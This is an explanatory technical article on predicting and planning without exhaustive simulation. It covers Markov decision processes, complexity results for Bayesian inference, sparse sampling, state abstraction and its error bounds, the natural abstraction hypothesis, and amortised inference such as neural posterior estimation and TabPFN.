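# Predicting outcomes without exhaustive simulation: algorithms for better-than-human inference and long-horizon planning

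## Why predicting by simulation is expensive

Predicting outcomes without exhaustive simulation is a problem in computer science and statistics. Exhaustive simulation works out what will happen, or what would happen if someone took a certain action, by computing every possible course of events step by step. It gives the right answer if the model of the world is correct, but in nearly every case of practical interest it requires more computation than any computer can perform. Every system that chooses actions by their consequences faces this problem, from a chess program to a shipping company routing its fleet.

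*Inference* is working out the probability of something unobserved from what is known, as when a doctor judges from symptoms how likely a disease is. *Prediction* is inference about the future. *Planning* is choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. Planning therefore depends on inference, so whatever makes inference take more computation makes planning take more too.

### A small decision problem

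Researchers usually state planning problems as *Markov decision processes*, or MDPs. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. Each combination of state and action has a reward and a set of transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each possible next state. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

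A workshop with a single machine makes a complete example.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | +10 | Good 90%, worn 10% |
| Good | Service | −5 | Good |
| Worn | Run | +10 | Worn 50%, broken 50% |
| Worn | Service | −5 | Good |
| Broken | Run | 0 | Broken |
| Broken | Service | −30 | Good |

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the *value* of a state is the discounted total of rewards that the owner can expect from there on. Under the best policy the values satisfy one equation:

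V(s) = max over actions a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

In words: take the reward now, add the discounted average value of wherever the action leads, and pick the action with the highest sum.

Suppose the owner of a worn machine must choose between running it and servicing it, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Over one step, running is worth 10 and servicing −5. Running is also better over two and three steps. Over four steps, servicing is better, at 19.0 against 17.4, and with no limit on the horizon the gap widens to 73.9 against 65.2. A planner with too short a horizon therefore wrecks the machine, even with a perfect model of it. Long horizons are worth having, but they require more computation.

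### The price of trying everything

Suppose a planner has 30 choices at each step, about as many as a chess player has in a typical position. Two steps allow 900 sequences of choices, and ten steps allow 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. A computer that evaluates a billion sequences a second would need about a week for ten steps and about 11 trillion years for twenty, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer thirty times as fast can search only one more step in the same time. Chance increases the count further. If every action has ten possible outcomes, each step branches 300 ways, and ten steps allow about 6 × 10²⁴ sequences of actions and outcomes.

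Much of that work is repetition. Many sequences pass through the same state, and by the Markov property the best continuation from a state is the same whichever sequence led there. *Dynamic programming* avoids the repetition by working backwards. It finds the value of each state with one step left, then uses those values to find the values with two steps left, and so on. In the workshop this takes six evaluations per step however long the horizon, while the number of action sequences doubles with every step. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) therefore classes the fully observed problem as solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

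But here the input is a table with a row for every state, and the number of states grows very quickly. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a situation make about 10¹⁵ states. Three hundred make 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Processes* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) concludes that these problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that practical algorithms for large ones had yet to be found. If the input is instead a very compact description, such as the three hundred facts and some rules for how they change, the polynomial guarantee no longer holds. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports the proven result that, for some very succinct descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

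### What random sampling saves

The oldest way to avoid simulating every possible course of events is *Monte Carlo sampling*, which simulates a limited number of random ones, called *rollouts*, and averages the results. If an event has probability p, the fraction of n independent rollouts in which it occurs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For an event with even odds, 10,000 rollouts give a standard error of half a percentage point. The error doesn't depend on the number of possible courses of events, so for a given p, 10,000 rollouts give the same precision whether the system has a thousand possible futures or 10⁹⁰.

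Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, halving it takes four times as many rollouts, and one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. Rare events require far more, because the error must be small relative to a tiny probability. Estimating a one-in-a-million chance to within 10% takes about 10⁸ rollouts, in which the event occurs around 100 times, give or take 10. With only a million rollouts, there is a 37% chance that the event never occurs. If each rollout takes a second, 10⁸ of them take more than three years, which is one reason researchers are interested in deriving such probabilities from a system's structure, without sampling.

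Sampling also leaves the planner to choose which of the 6 × 10¹⁴ plans to run rollouts for, because it only estimates how one given plan will turn out.

### What the hardness results prove

Complexity theorists have found that, in the general case, a cleverer algorithm mostly cannot avoid all this computation, but their results depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

The results on inference concern *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Inference here means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary networks is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in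 NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains why exact inference can be hard. A Bayesian network can encode *satisfiability*, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. In this encoding, a fair coin flip sets each variable, and additional nodes compute the formula from the flips. With n variables, the probability that the last node is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Exact inference would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution and how many solutions it has.

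Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that settling for a rough answer does not make the problem easier in general. An estimate within a factor of two of the true probability must be zero when that probability is zero and positive otherwise, so it still decides satisfiability. For absolute error, suppose a method can estimate any conditional probability with an error below 0.5. We use it to estimate the probability that the formula's first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has that variable true. If the estimate is less than 0.5, the true probability is below one, so some solution has it false. We fix the variable accordingly and repeat with the next one. After n estimates we have a solution, if there is one. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* states the same threshold of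 0.5, which is also the largest error a program can make if it answers "one half" to every question.

Randomisation does not make the general case tractable. Huggins reports that a fast randomised algorithm with either guarantee would imply a relation between complexity classes that theorists have good reason to disbelieve. This is consistent with the square-root rule above, because plain sampling works well for the probability of an event before any evidence comes in. Once there is evidence, the simplest sampler has to discard every rollout that does not match it, which is almost all of them when the evidence is itself a one-in-2ⁿ event. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, add that for such samplers it is NP-hard even to determine whether a finite number of samples would be enough, because that depends on whether the probability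 in question is exactly zero.

Planning gets harder in a similar way when the planner cannot see the whole state, as when the workshop owner can hear the machine but cannot inspect it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning under such partial observation is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. That class includes all of NP. Intuitively, a plan now needs an action for every possible history of observations, and with ten possible readings per step there are 10¹⁰ histories after ten steps. Planning with no observations at all is easier (NP-complete), because a plan is then a single list of actions. They also showed that an efficient procedure for following the optimal policy is unlikely to exist, even after unlimited computation in advance. Training is therefore unlikely to remove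 the difficulty, though this result applies only to optimal policies and not to merely good ones.

Most of these hardness theorems rest on the unproven belief that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms; *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes in a footnote that no formal proof exists. They are also worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast and accurate on *every* network or decision problem, but not one that is fast and accurate on typical ones. The theorems apply to people as much as to computers, since a human planner has no way around satisfiability either, so hardness alone doesn't show whether a machine could predict better than a person.

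### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed what sampling can achieve in planning without assumptions about the problem. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state, it calls the simulator C times for each of the k actions. It repeats this from every state returned, down to a depth of H steps. It then works up from the bottom of the resulting tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state.

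The computation required is on the order of (kC)ᴴ, and neither C nor H depends on the number of states, which may be infinite. The tree covers a vanishingly small fraction of the possible outcomes, but that is enough because planning needs only an average over next states. A handful of samples can estimate that average well, even though they represent the full distribution poorly.

The running time still grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Suppose there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9, and the policy must come within 0.1 of the best possible value, which can be as high as 10. The theorem's formula then gives a depth of 101 steps and about 9 trillion samples per action at every node, and the resulting bound on the running time has more than 1,300 digits. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting shrinks the effect of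 errors. This reduces the bound to its square root, which still has more than 600 digits.

A better analysis might lower that figure a great deal, but the same paper proves that in some MDPs, any planner equipped only with a simulator must make a number of calls exponential in the horizon. The proof uses a tree of two-way choices, H levels deep, with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and none elsewhere. The planner must find that leaf to get the reward, and simulator calls reveal nothing about its location until one reaches it. For the settings above, this lower bound is only about four million calls. The paper leaves the gap between the two bounds as an open problem.

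### Where shortcuts come from

In that tree, every wrong turn looks exactly like the right one until the last step. In chess, by contrast, a player who loses a queen for nothing usually has a worse position at once, and in the workshop, a worn machine is already worth less than a good one. Most problems that people care about contain such clues, and the bound doesn't apply to methods that use them, because it covers only planners with no other information. Kearns and colleagues point to two ways around the bound. If only a few states are reachable from the present one, merging duplicates keeps the tree small. If an estimate of the value function is available, it can replace everything below the point where the tree stops.

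Some classes of network also have a structure that permits exact inference in less than exponential time. Others can be approximated in polynomial time because their conditional probabilities are not extreme. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found a randomised algorithm that does this, and they tie the hardness of approximation to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard, because near-certain links allow a network to imitate a logical formula. Narrowing the set of plans can also help. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng prove that choosing a near-best strategy from a restricted class can take a finite amount of simulated data even when the partially observed problem is infinitely large.

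None of this shows that any particular real problem has usable structure. Some processes may have none. A process is computationally irreducible when no method gives its result substantially faster than running it. Each problem therefore has to be checked for structure separately, and a method that exploits one kind of structure will fail on problems that lack it.

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prediction method that assumes almost nothing about the data, now called *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts by weighted vote. If any program generates the data, the total error of these predictions over an unlimited future is finite, and in that sense it is as good as a general predictor can be. But the method is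 uncomputable, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program will ever produce its next output. Capping program length and running time makes it computable but still impractical, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, the length of about 38 characters of text.

### Three meanings of "better than human"

A simulation needs facts to start from as well as computation. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, uses this point to argue against the idea that simulated practice could take AI far beyond human ability. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the whole position is visible on the board. Simulating an invasion of Taiwan would require the true troop positions, the morale on both sides and the mood of the American public, and reasoning from first principles can't supply these facts.

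I find that convincing as an argument that prediction needs data, but less so as an argument about how good prediction can get, because human strategists lack the same facts. Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the limits to prediction are real but don't imply that people are already close to them. How far prediction can improve on human performance is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "better" means.

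"Better than human" may mean more accurate on average over many questions of the same kind, accurate further ahead (as when one weather service's five-day forecast is as good as another's three-day forecast), or less often badly wrong. A forecaster can be better in one of these senses and worse in another. Suppose a person and a program each forecast 100 yes-or-no events. The person puts 80% on one outcome every time and is right 80 times. The program puts 99% on one outcome every time and is right 90 times. The program has a much better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (lower is better), with 0.098 to the person's 0.16. Yet the program put 99% on ten outcomes that did not occur. Someone who takes precautions at 80% and skips them at 99% would be unprepared ten times when relying on the program and never when relying on the person.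 Being less often badly wrong may matter most for long plans, and an average score does not show how often a forecaster is badly wrong.

The known shortcuts save different kinds of work. State abstraction leaves out details, so that one coarse state stands for many detailed ones. Amortised inference trains a network on many cases in advance, so that each new case takes a single fast pass. A world model learned from data predicts the next state when nobody has written a simulator or the simulator is too slow. Temporal abstraction predicts or plans in units that each cover many elementary steps, so fewer steps are needed. Search with a learned value function follows a few promising lines for a few steps and estimates the rest. Mechanistic estimation replaces rollouts with analysis of how the system works, and is most attractive for rare events that a million rollouts would probably miss or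 barely catch.

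## Which details a prediction can leave out

Suppose a robot has to find its charger in a building with 1,000 possible positions and 20 lamps, each on or off. A full description gives the robot's position and the setting of every lamp, so there are 1,000 × 2²⁰ states, or about 10⁹. If the lamps affect neither the robot's movements nor its rewards, a planner can ignore them and work with 1,000 states. With four actions, one step of dynamic programming then takes 4,000 evaluations instead of about 4 billion.

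Ignoring the lamps is an example of *state abstraction*. Formally, a state abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). The planner treats all detailed states with the same φ(s) as one state. The plan still has as many steps as before, and temporal abstraction is the method for reducing that number.

A planner that works with groups of detailed states needs a reward and a set of transition probabilities for each group. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines these as weighted averages over the states in the group, with any weights that add up to one. Averaging does no harm if the states in a group are alike in the ways that matter, so the hard part is deciding which states to merge.

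### When merging is safe

The strict condition is *bisimulation*. A planner may merge states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)  and  Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summing over all s′ in G.

In words, each action must give the same reward in both states and have the same chance of leading into each group. The chances of reaching individual states within a group can differ. The abstraction therefore still holds if the robot's lamps flicker at random, because every flicker leads to another state in the same group.

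Under a weaker condition, the planner may merge two states if every action has the same value in both, even if the rewards arrive at different times or by different routes. The value of action a in state s, written Q*(s, a), is the discounted total reward that the robot can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Some learned world models similarly preserve only value.

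*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) lists both conditions among five, ordered from strictest to loosest. The same researchers restate the main results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table also covers *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without a model.

| Merged states agree on | Does planning with the groups give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning with the groups? |
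|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions into each group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last condition can fail even though the robot should do the same thing in all the merged states. Suppose "forward" is the best action in two rooms, but earns 10 in one and nothing in the other. A robot in the corridor has to choose a room, and a planner that has merged the rooms has no basis for the choice.

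Merging states also misses some regularities. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses walking as an example. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is on the ground, and the left leg when the right is. A planner can treat these two situations as equivalent only if it also matches the right-leg command in one with the left-leg command in the other. Rosas therefore groups states and actions together.

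### One lamp that matters

Now suppose that lamp 7 is lit exactly when a certain door is locked, and that the lock never changes during the trip. Just outside the door, "forward" takes the robot through if the lamp is off and leaves it in place if the lamp is on. Under bisimulation, the planner can no longer merge two states at that position that differ in lamp 7.

The planner then has to split the states one step further from the door too. From there, the robot moves to the position outside the door whether the lamp is on or off, but the states at that position now fall into two groups, depending on the lamp. The same applies two steps back, and so on to every position from which the robot can reach the door. If it can reach the door from anywhere in the building, there are 2,000 groups. The other 19 lamps remain irrelevant, and merging states that differ only in those lamps is still correct.

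The weaker condition restores some of the lost merges. Suppose that from 700 of the positions, the best route to the charger avoids the door whatever the robot does first. The lock then has no effect on the value of any action there, so the planner needs one group for each of those positions and two for each of the other 300, or 1,300 groups in all.

A planner that keeps the original 1,000 groups gets a wrong model. If it weights the locked and unlocked states equally, the door in its model has an independent 50% chance of opening on each attempt. The predicted probability that the robot is still outside after ten attempts is then 1 in 1,024, but the true probability is 1 in 2, because a locked door stays locked. If the detour is long, the best plan in the merged model is to keep trying the door, and in the half of cases where the door is locked, the robot would keep trying forever.

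The same thing happens in Tiger, a standard test problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and opening the wrong door carries a heavy penalty. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) derives a guarantee for models that merge situations that look the same to an agent. In Tiger the guarantee is empty because the penalty depends on the tiger's location, which the observations do not determine.

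### What an almost-right merge can cost

Exact agreement is rare outside textbook examples. Abel and colleagues therefore studied approximate abstractions, in which merged states may differ by up to ε in the value of any action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that following the best abstract policy in the real problem loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the true best policy. The proof has three steps. Averaging within groups adds an error of at most ε at each step, and with discounting these errors total at most ε/(1−γ). The planner may therefore overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can cost 2ε/(1−γ). It may make such a mistake at every step, and summing over the steps with discounting gives the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

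| Discount factor γ | Greatest possible value | Loss allowed by the bound at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 200 when the maximum possible return is 100, so it guarantees nothing, even though the merged states agree to within a ten-thousandth of that maximum. At this discount factor, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005, and guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1% of the maximum requires ε ≤ 0.00005.

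The corresponding bound for states with similar rewards and transitions is much worse, because it also grows with the number of detailed states. With 1,000 detailed states and the same ε and γ, the loss can be as large as about 20 million under this bound. Newer work has not removed the dependence on the horizon, and a bound in *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) still contains the factor 1/(1−γ)².

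Approximate abstraction can still work well over long horizons, because the bound is a ceiling on the loss in any problem and the actual loss can be far below it. Abel and colleagues tested five small problems at γ = 0.95. In one, a taxi picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states and lost no value, though the bound allowed a loss of 16 to 20 out of a possible 20. Above that range, performance collapsed because the groups no longer held the information needed to complete a trip, and an incomplete trip earns no reward. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact abstraction could not merge any. Approximate merging gradually reduced the number of states, and value declined gradually as well.

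These experiments are weak evidence about problems too large to solve completely, because the researchers solved each problem before merging any states. The experiments do show that the bound poorly predicts the typical loss, and that the loss depends heavily on whether a problem has one narrow route to success or many good ones.

To get closer to typical behaviour, *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights the differences between states by how often the agent visits them, which permits much more merging than a worst-case rule. However, the weights depend on the agent's policy, so an abstraction built for one policy may be wrong for another that visits different states. Performance also depends on how the planner turns an abstract policy back into detailed actions. In *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and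 corresponding regret bounds*, a more careful method of doing this had a better guarantee and performed significantly better on randomly generated problems.

### Why temperature and pressure work

Some of the most successful abstractions in science discard nearly all the detail of what they describe. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording the position and velocity of each takes six numbers, or about 1.5 × 10²³ in total, yet temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how the air will behave in a pump or a tyre. For example, halving the volume at constant temperature doubles the pressure.

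This works partly because pressure is an average over many impacts. By the same square-root rule that governs sampling, an average over 2.5 × 10²² independent molecules varies by less than one part in 10¹¹. But averaging alone is not enough, because collisions quickly make some averages useless, such as the average velocity of a thousand molecules chosen in advance. Temperature lasts because it reflects the total energy of the gas, which stays constant in a sealed, insulated container whatever the individual molecules do.

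Almost all the detailed states with the same temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same next summary, so bisimulation very nearly holds. The exceptions, such as arrangements in which every molecule is about to rush into one half of the container, are so rare that no one will ever see one. For some cellular automata, which are simple grid worlds that a computer runs, a coarse description of the current state is also enough to predict the next coarse description.

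The summary is enough to answer only some questions. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) points out that nobody can use temperature and pressure to predict which molecule will hit a particular patch of glass at noon. Similarly, the robot can leave the lamps out of its predictions when it is looking for its charger, but not when its task is to save electricity.

### The cost of finding the groups

The main objection to state abstraction is that finding a good abstraction may be as hard as solving the original problem. Jong and Stone write in a set of presentation slides that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies". Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so trying every grouping is impractical. The weaker condition depends on the values of actions under the best policy, and anyone who has those values has already solved the problem. Abel and colleagues accept that this often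 defeats the purpose of exact abstraction.

Bisimulation avoids the circularity because checking it requires only the rewards and transition probabilities. An algorithm can start with large groups of states and split them until the condition holds, but it has to go through every detailed state, and the robot has 10⁹ of them. Finding the smallest model that is approximately equivalent to a given one is also NP-hard.

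If the model is written as a set of rules, a program can check whether any lamp appears in the rules for movement or reward. If none does, the program can drop all 20 lamps without listing any states.

Another approach is to work out which variables matter once and reuse the result. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of related problems, find an abstraction for each, and keep every variable that mattered in at least one of them. They ignore the other variables in new problems of the same kind. They admit that the discovery times are "daunting", but the result can be reused on many problems. If discovery takes as long as solving 20 problems and the abstraction then saves 90% of the work on each new one, the time saved exceeds the discovery time after 23 new problems. In their example, a grid world with two coordinates, a colour and a counter, merging states that had the same value for every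 action removed the counter. Merging states that had the same best action and the same value for it removed the colour as well, and planning still gave optimal policies. The method is less safe if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual, because a variable that never mattered in the sample may matter in the new problem.

A planner can also begin with a crude abstraction and improve it. Rosas splits the error in the estimated values into one part due to unfinished learning within the abstraction and another due to the abstraction itself. The planner refines the groups once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since more practice at the same level of detail would then gain little. In small test problems, this gave near-optimal results with much of the information about states and actions removed. Coarse groups also help when data are scarce. *Abstraction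 Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that a finer abstraction can represent the problem more accurately, but a coarser one has fewer quantities to estimate, so each estimate is more accurate.

These methods answer the objection when a problem's rules can be read, when it belongs to a family of similar problems, or when a rough first attempt is acceptable. They don't make a single, unfamiliar problem with no visible structure any easier.

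### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the physical world rarely presents such problems. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that there are small summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction, and that many kinds of minds and learning systems should converge on them. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it in similar words. If Wentworth is right, a system that learns to predict the world well should learn good abstractions in the process.

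A prediction can leave out most details because they have no lasting effect on anything far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but the movement of each of the cat's hairs makes no difference that the mouse could predict. Wentworth's *telephone theorem* makes part of this precise. When information passes along a chain in which each link depends only on the one before, the amount of information about the starting point can't increase. It therefore levels off, and the information that survives far down the chain passes from link to link almost without loss.

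The most developed results concern *latent variables*, which are the unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain its data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make identical predictions but explain them with different latent variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. In the simplest case, with data in two parts, a latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

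- Given the latent variable, the two parts are independent of each other.
- Either part on its own is enough to determine the latent variable.

In an example from a companion post, also called *Natural Latents*, Alice draws random purple and green lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are natural because anyone can read them off either picture and the pictures have nothing else in common.

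Suppose a different variable, Λ, also explains the resemblance, so that the two pictures are independent given Λ. Then the green lines in Alice's picture must be independent of those in Bob's, given Λ. But they are the same lines, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is fixed. So Λ, like any other variable that makes the pictures independent, must determine the green lines. Wentworth and Lorell show that such guarantees still hold when the conditions are met only approximately, and that without further assumptions no more general conditions would guarantee a translation. In a gas, the average energy corresponds to the green lines. The companion post describes it as a natural latent between the states of the gas at different times, because chaos erases all other information.

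The evidence that real learning systems converge is mixed. People often grasp a new concept such as snow from one or two examples, which would be surprising if every way of dividing up the world were equally plausible. Neural networks trained separately on images often develop similar internal features, and researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. But Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained on the same algebraic tasks learned different representations, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. Agreement between AI systems is hard to interpret because most of them learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so they may be converging on the human view of the world. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and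 ten full-time researchers are working on the question.

Another limitation is that the theory's results depend on how one divides a system into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, because either position reveals the side. But the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them may share none, and physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, so some variables are naturally better choices than others, but a centre of mass is also an ordinary choice. The theorems also leave open whether the shared summaries are small enough to be useful to a planner.

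The most serious gap for planning concerns computation. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes two agents who already predict equally well, so it cannot show how much computation it takes to predict that well. It also doesn't address whether the information in the data can feasibly be extracted. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, even when the output contains all the information in the input. A natural abstraction could be hidden in the data in the same way, so even a proof that good summaries exist would not answer the objection that finding them takes too much computation.

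## Training a network to do inference in advance

*Amortised inference* does most of the computation before a question is asked, but unlike state abstraction, it doesn't make the problem smaller. A developer trains a neural network on many examples, and each later inference takes one pass through the network, often only milliseconds. Learned weather models and chess networks that choose moves without search use the same idea.

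*Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) describes amortised inference as the flexible reuse of earlier inferences to answer related questions, in contrast to *memoryless* algorithms, which repeat all the work even for a repeated question. Most standard methods, including *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) and *variational inference*, are memoryless and must start again for each new dataset. MCMC starts from a guess about the unknown quantities, proposes changes, and accepts or rejects each one according to how well the new guess fits the data and the prior. After many steps, the guesses approximate a sample from the posterior. Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts one of them to match the posterior as closely as possible.

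People seem to reuse some of their inferences. Gershman and Goodman showed 146 people a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked how likely particular officers were to defect. Answering one question involved answering a simpler one as a step. When the simpler question came first, people's answers to the two questions were correlated (0.28). The correlation was not significant when the harder question came first. In a second experiment, people who had seen the simpler question first also sped up more on the harder one. The effect is modest, and the task was small.

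*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) introduced an early algorithm of this kind for Bayesian networks. The algorithm estimates in advance the probabilities of causes given their effects. A sampler can then start from the observations and work backwards to a likely explanation, which avoids wasting rollouts that don't match the evidence.

### Learning from simulated cases

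*Neural posterior estimation* applies the idea to any process that a computer can simulate.

1. Draw a value of the unknown cause θ from the prior, which is the probability distribution over causes before anyone has seen the data.
2. Run the simulator with that θ to produce data x.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a network that takes x and outputs a distribution q(θ | x). Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs.
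4. Give the network the real data. Its output is the approximate posterior.

The simulator only runs from cause to effect, which is the easy direction. The true cause in every training case is known because it was chosen in step 1, so training the network doesn't require computing a posterior.

To see why this loss leads to the posterior, take all the simulated cases that produced the same data, and suppose 70% of them had cause A and 30% cause B. If the network gives A a probability of q, its average loss on these cases is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). That comes to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 0.69 at q = 0.5, and the minimum is 0.61 at q = 0.7. Since the cases came from the prior and the simulator, 70% is also the posterior probability of A. In general,

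average loss = average over x of KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) ) + a constant

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true posterior p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The constant is the uncertainty that remains in the true posterior, which no network can reduce. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for reaching this minimum. The number of simulations must grow without limit, and the network must be flexible enough to represent the posterior. Training must also find the minimum, which nobody can guarantee.

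Suppose a coin will be tossed ten times, and its chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before the tosses, a computer draws a million possible values for this chance, simulates ten tosses with each, and trains a network to estimate the chance from the number of heads, using squared error as the loss. The average of a group of values minimizes the squared error, so for seven heads the network learns to output the average chance among the roughly 91,000 simulated coins that gave seven heads.

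The exact posterior mean is (heads + 1)/12, or 0.667 for seven heads. This is lower than the observed 70% because the prior has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail. The network's estimates approach this formula although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. The network learns only the mean when trained with squared error. Training with the logarithmic loss would let it learn the whole posterior, which has a standard deviation of 0.13 for seven heads.

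### When training pays for itself

Training is worthwhile only if there are enough cases to share its cost:

break-even number of cases = training cost ÷ (old cost per case − new cost per case)

*Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with MCMC on the drift diffusion model, which explains quick decisions as a build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Training the network for an experiment with four conditions took 28.33 minutes. With 100 trials per condition, MCMC took 7.5 seconds per dataset and the trained network took about 2 milliseconds, so the network takes less total time, including training, once there are at least 227 datasets. With 500 trials per condition, MCMC takes 39.28 seconds per dataset and that minimum falls to 44.

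A psychologist with 30 participants would therefore save computing time by using MCMC. For a million participants, as in one study that Wu and colleagues mention, MCMC would take 87 days at 7.5 seconds each, while the network would take about an hour, including training. Training some systems takes an enormous amount of energy. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of the language model BLOOM. Its training used about 433 megawatt-hours, roughly the yearly electricity use of 70 Australian households, but the finished model can run on a single graphics processor.

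The formula assumes that later cases are similar enough to the training cases for the same network to handle them. The four-condition network could not take data from a six-condition experiment, and training a six-condition network took another 40 minutes. To avoid retraining for each design, Wu and colleagues split the data into pairs of conditions, ran the same pairwise network on every pair, and combined the resulting posteriors. The pairwise network took 20 minutes to train and worked for both designs, but it was less accurate. With 100 trials per condition in the four-condition experiment, its average error in the estimated threshold was 0.106, compared with 0.061 for the four-condition network.

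### TabPFN and prediction from tables

A *prior-fitted network* covers far more cases because its prior includes many different processes that could have generated the data. The best-known example is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. It makes predictions from tables, such as one with a row for each patient, columns of test results, and a last column showing whether the patient has diabetes.

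In training, a program repeatedly creates a random process, uses it to generate a table, and hides the last column in some of the rows. The network predicts the hidden entries from the rest of the table. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that most versions trained on tables generated by structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that minimising the training loss brings the network's output close to the *posterior predictive distribution*. This is the probability of each possible entry, averaged over all the processes that could have produced the visible rows, with more weight on the more probable processes.

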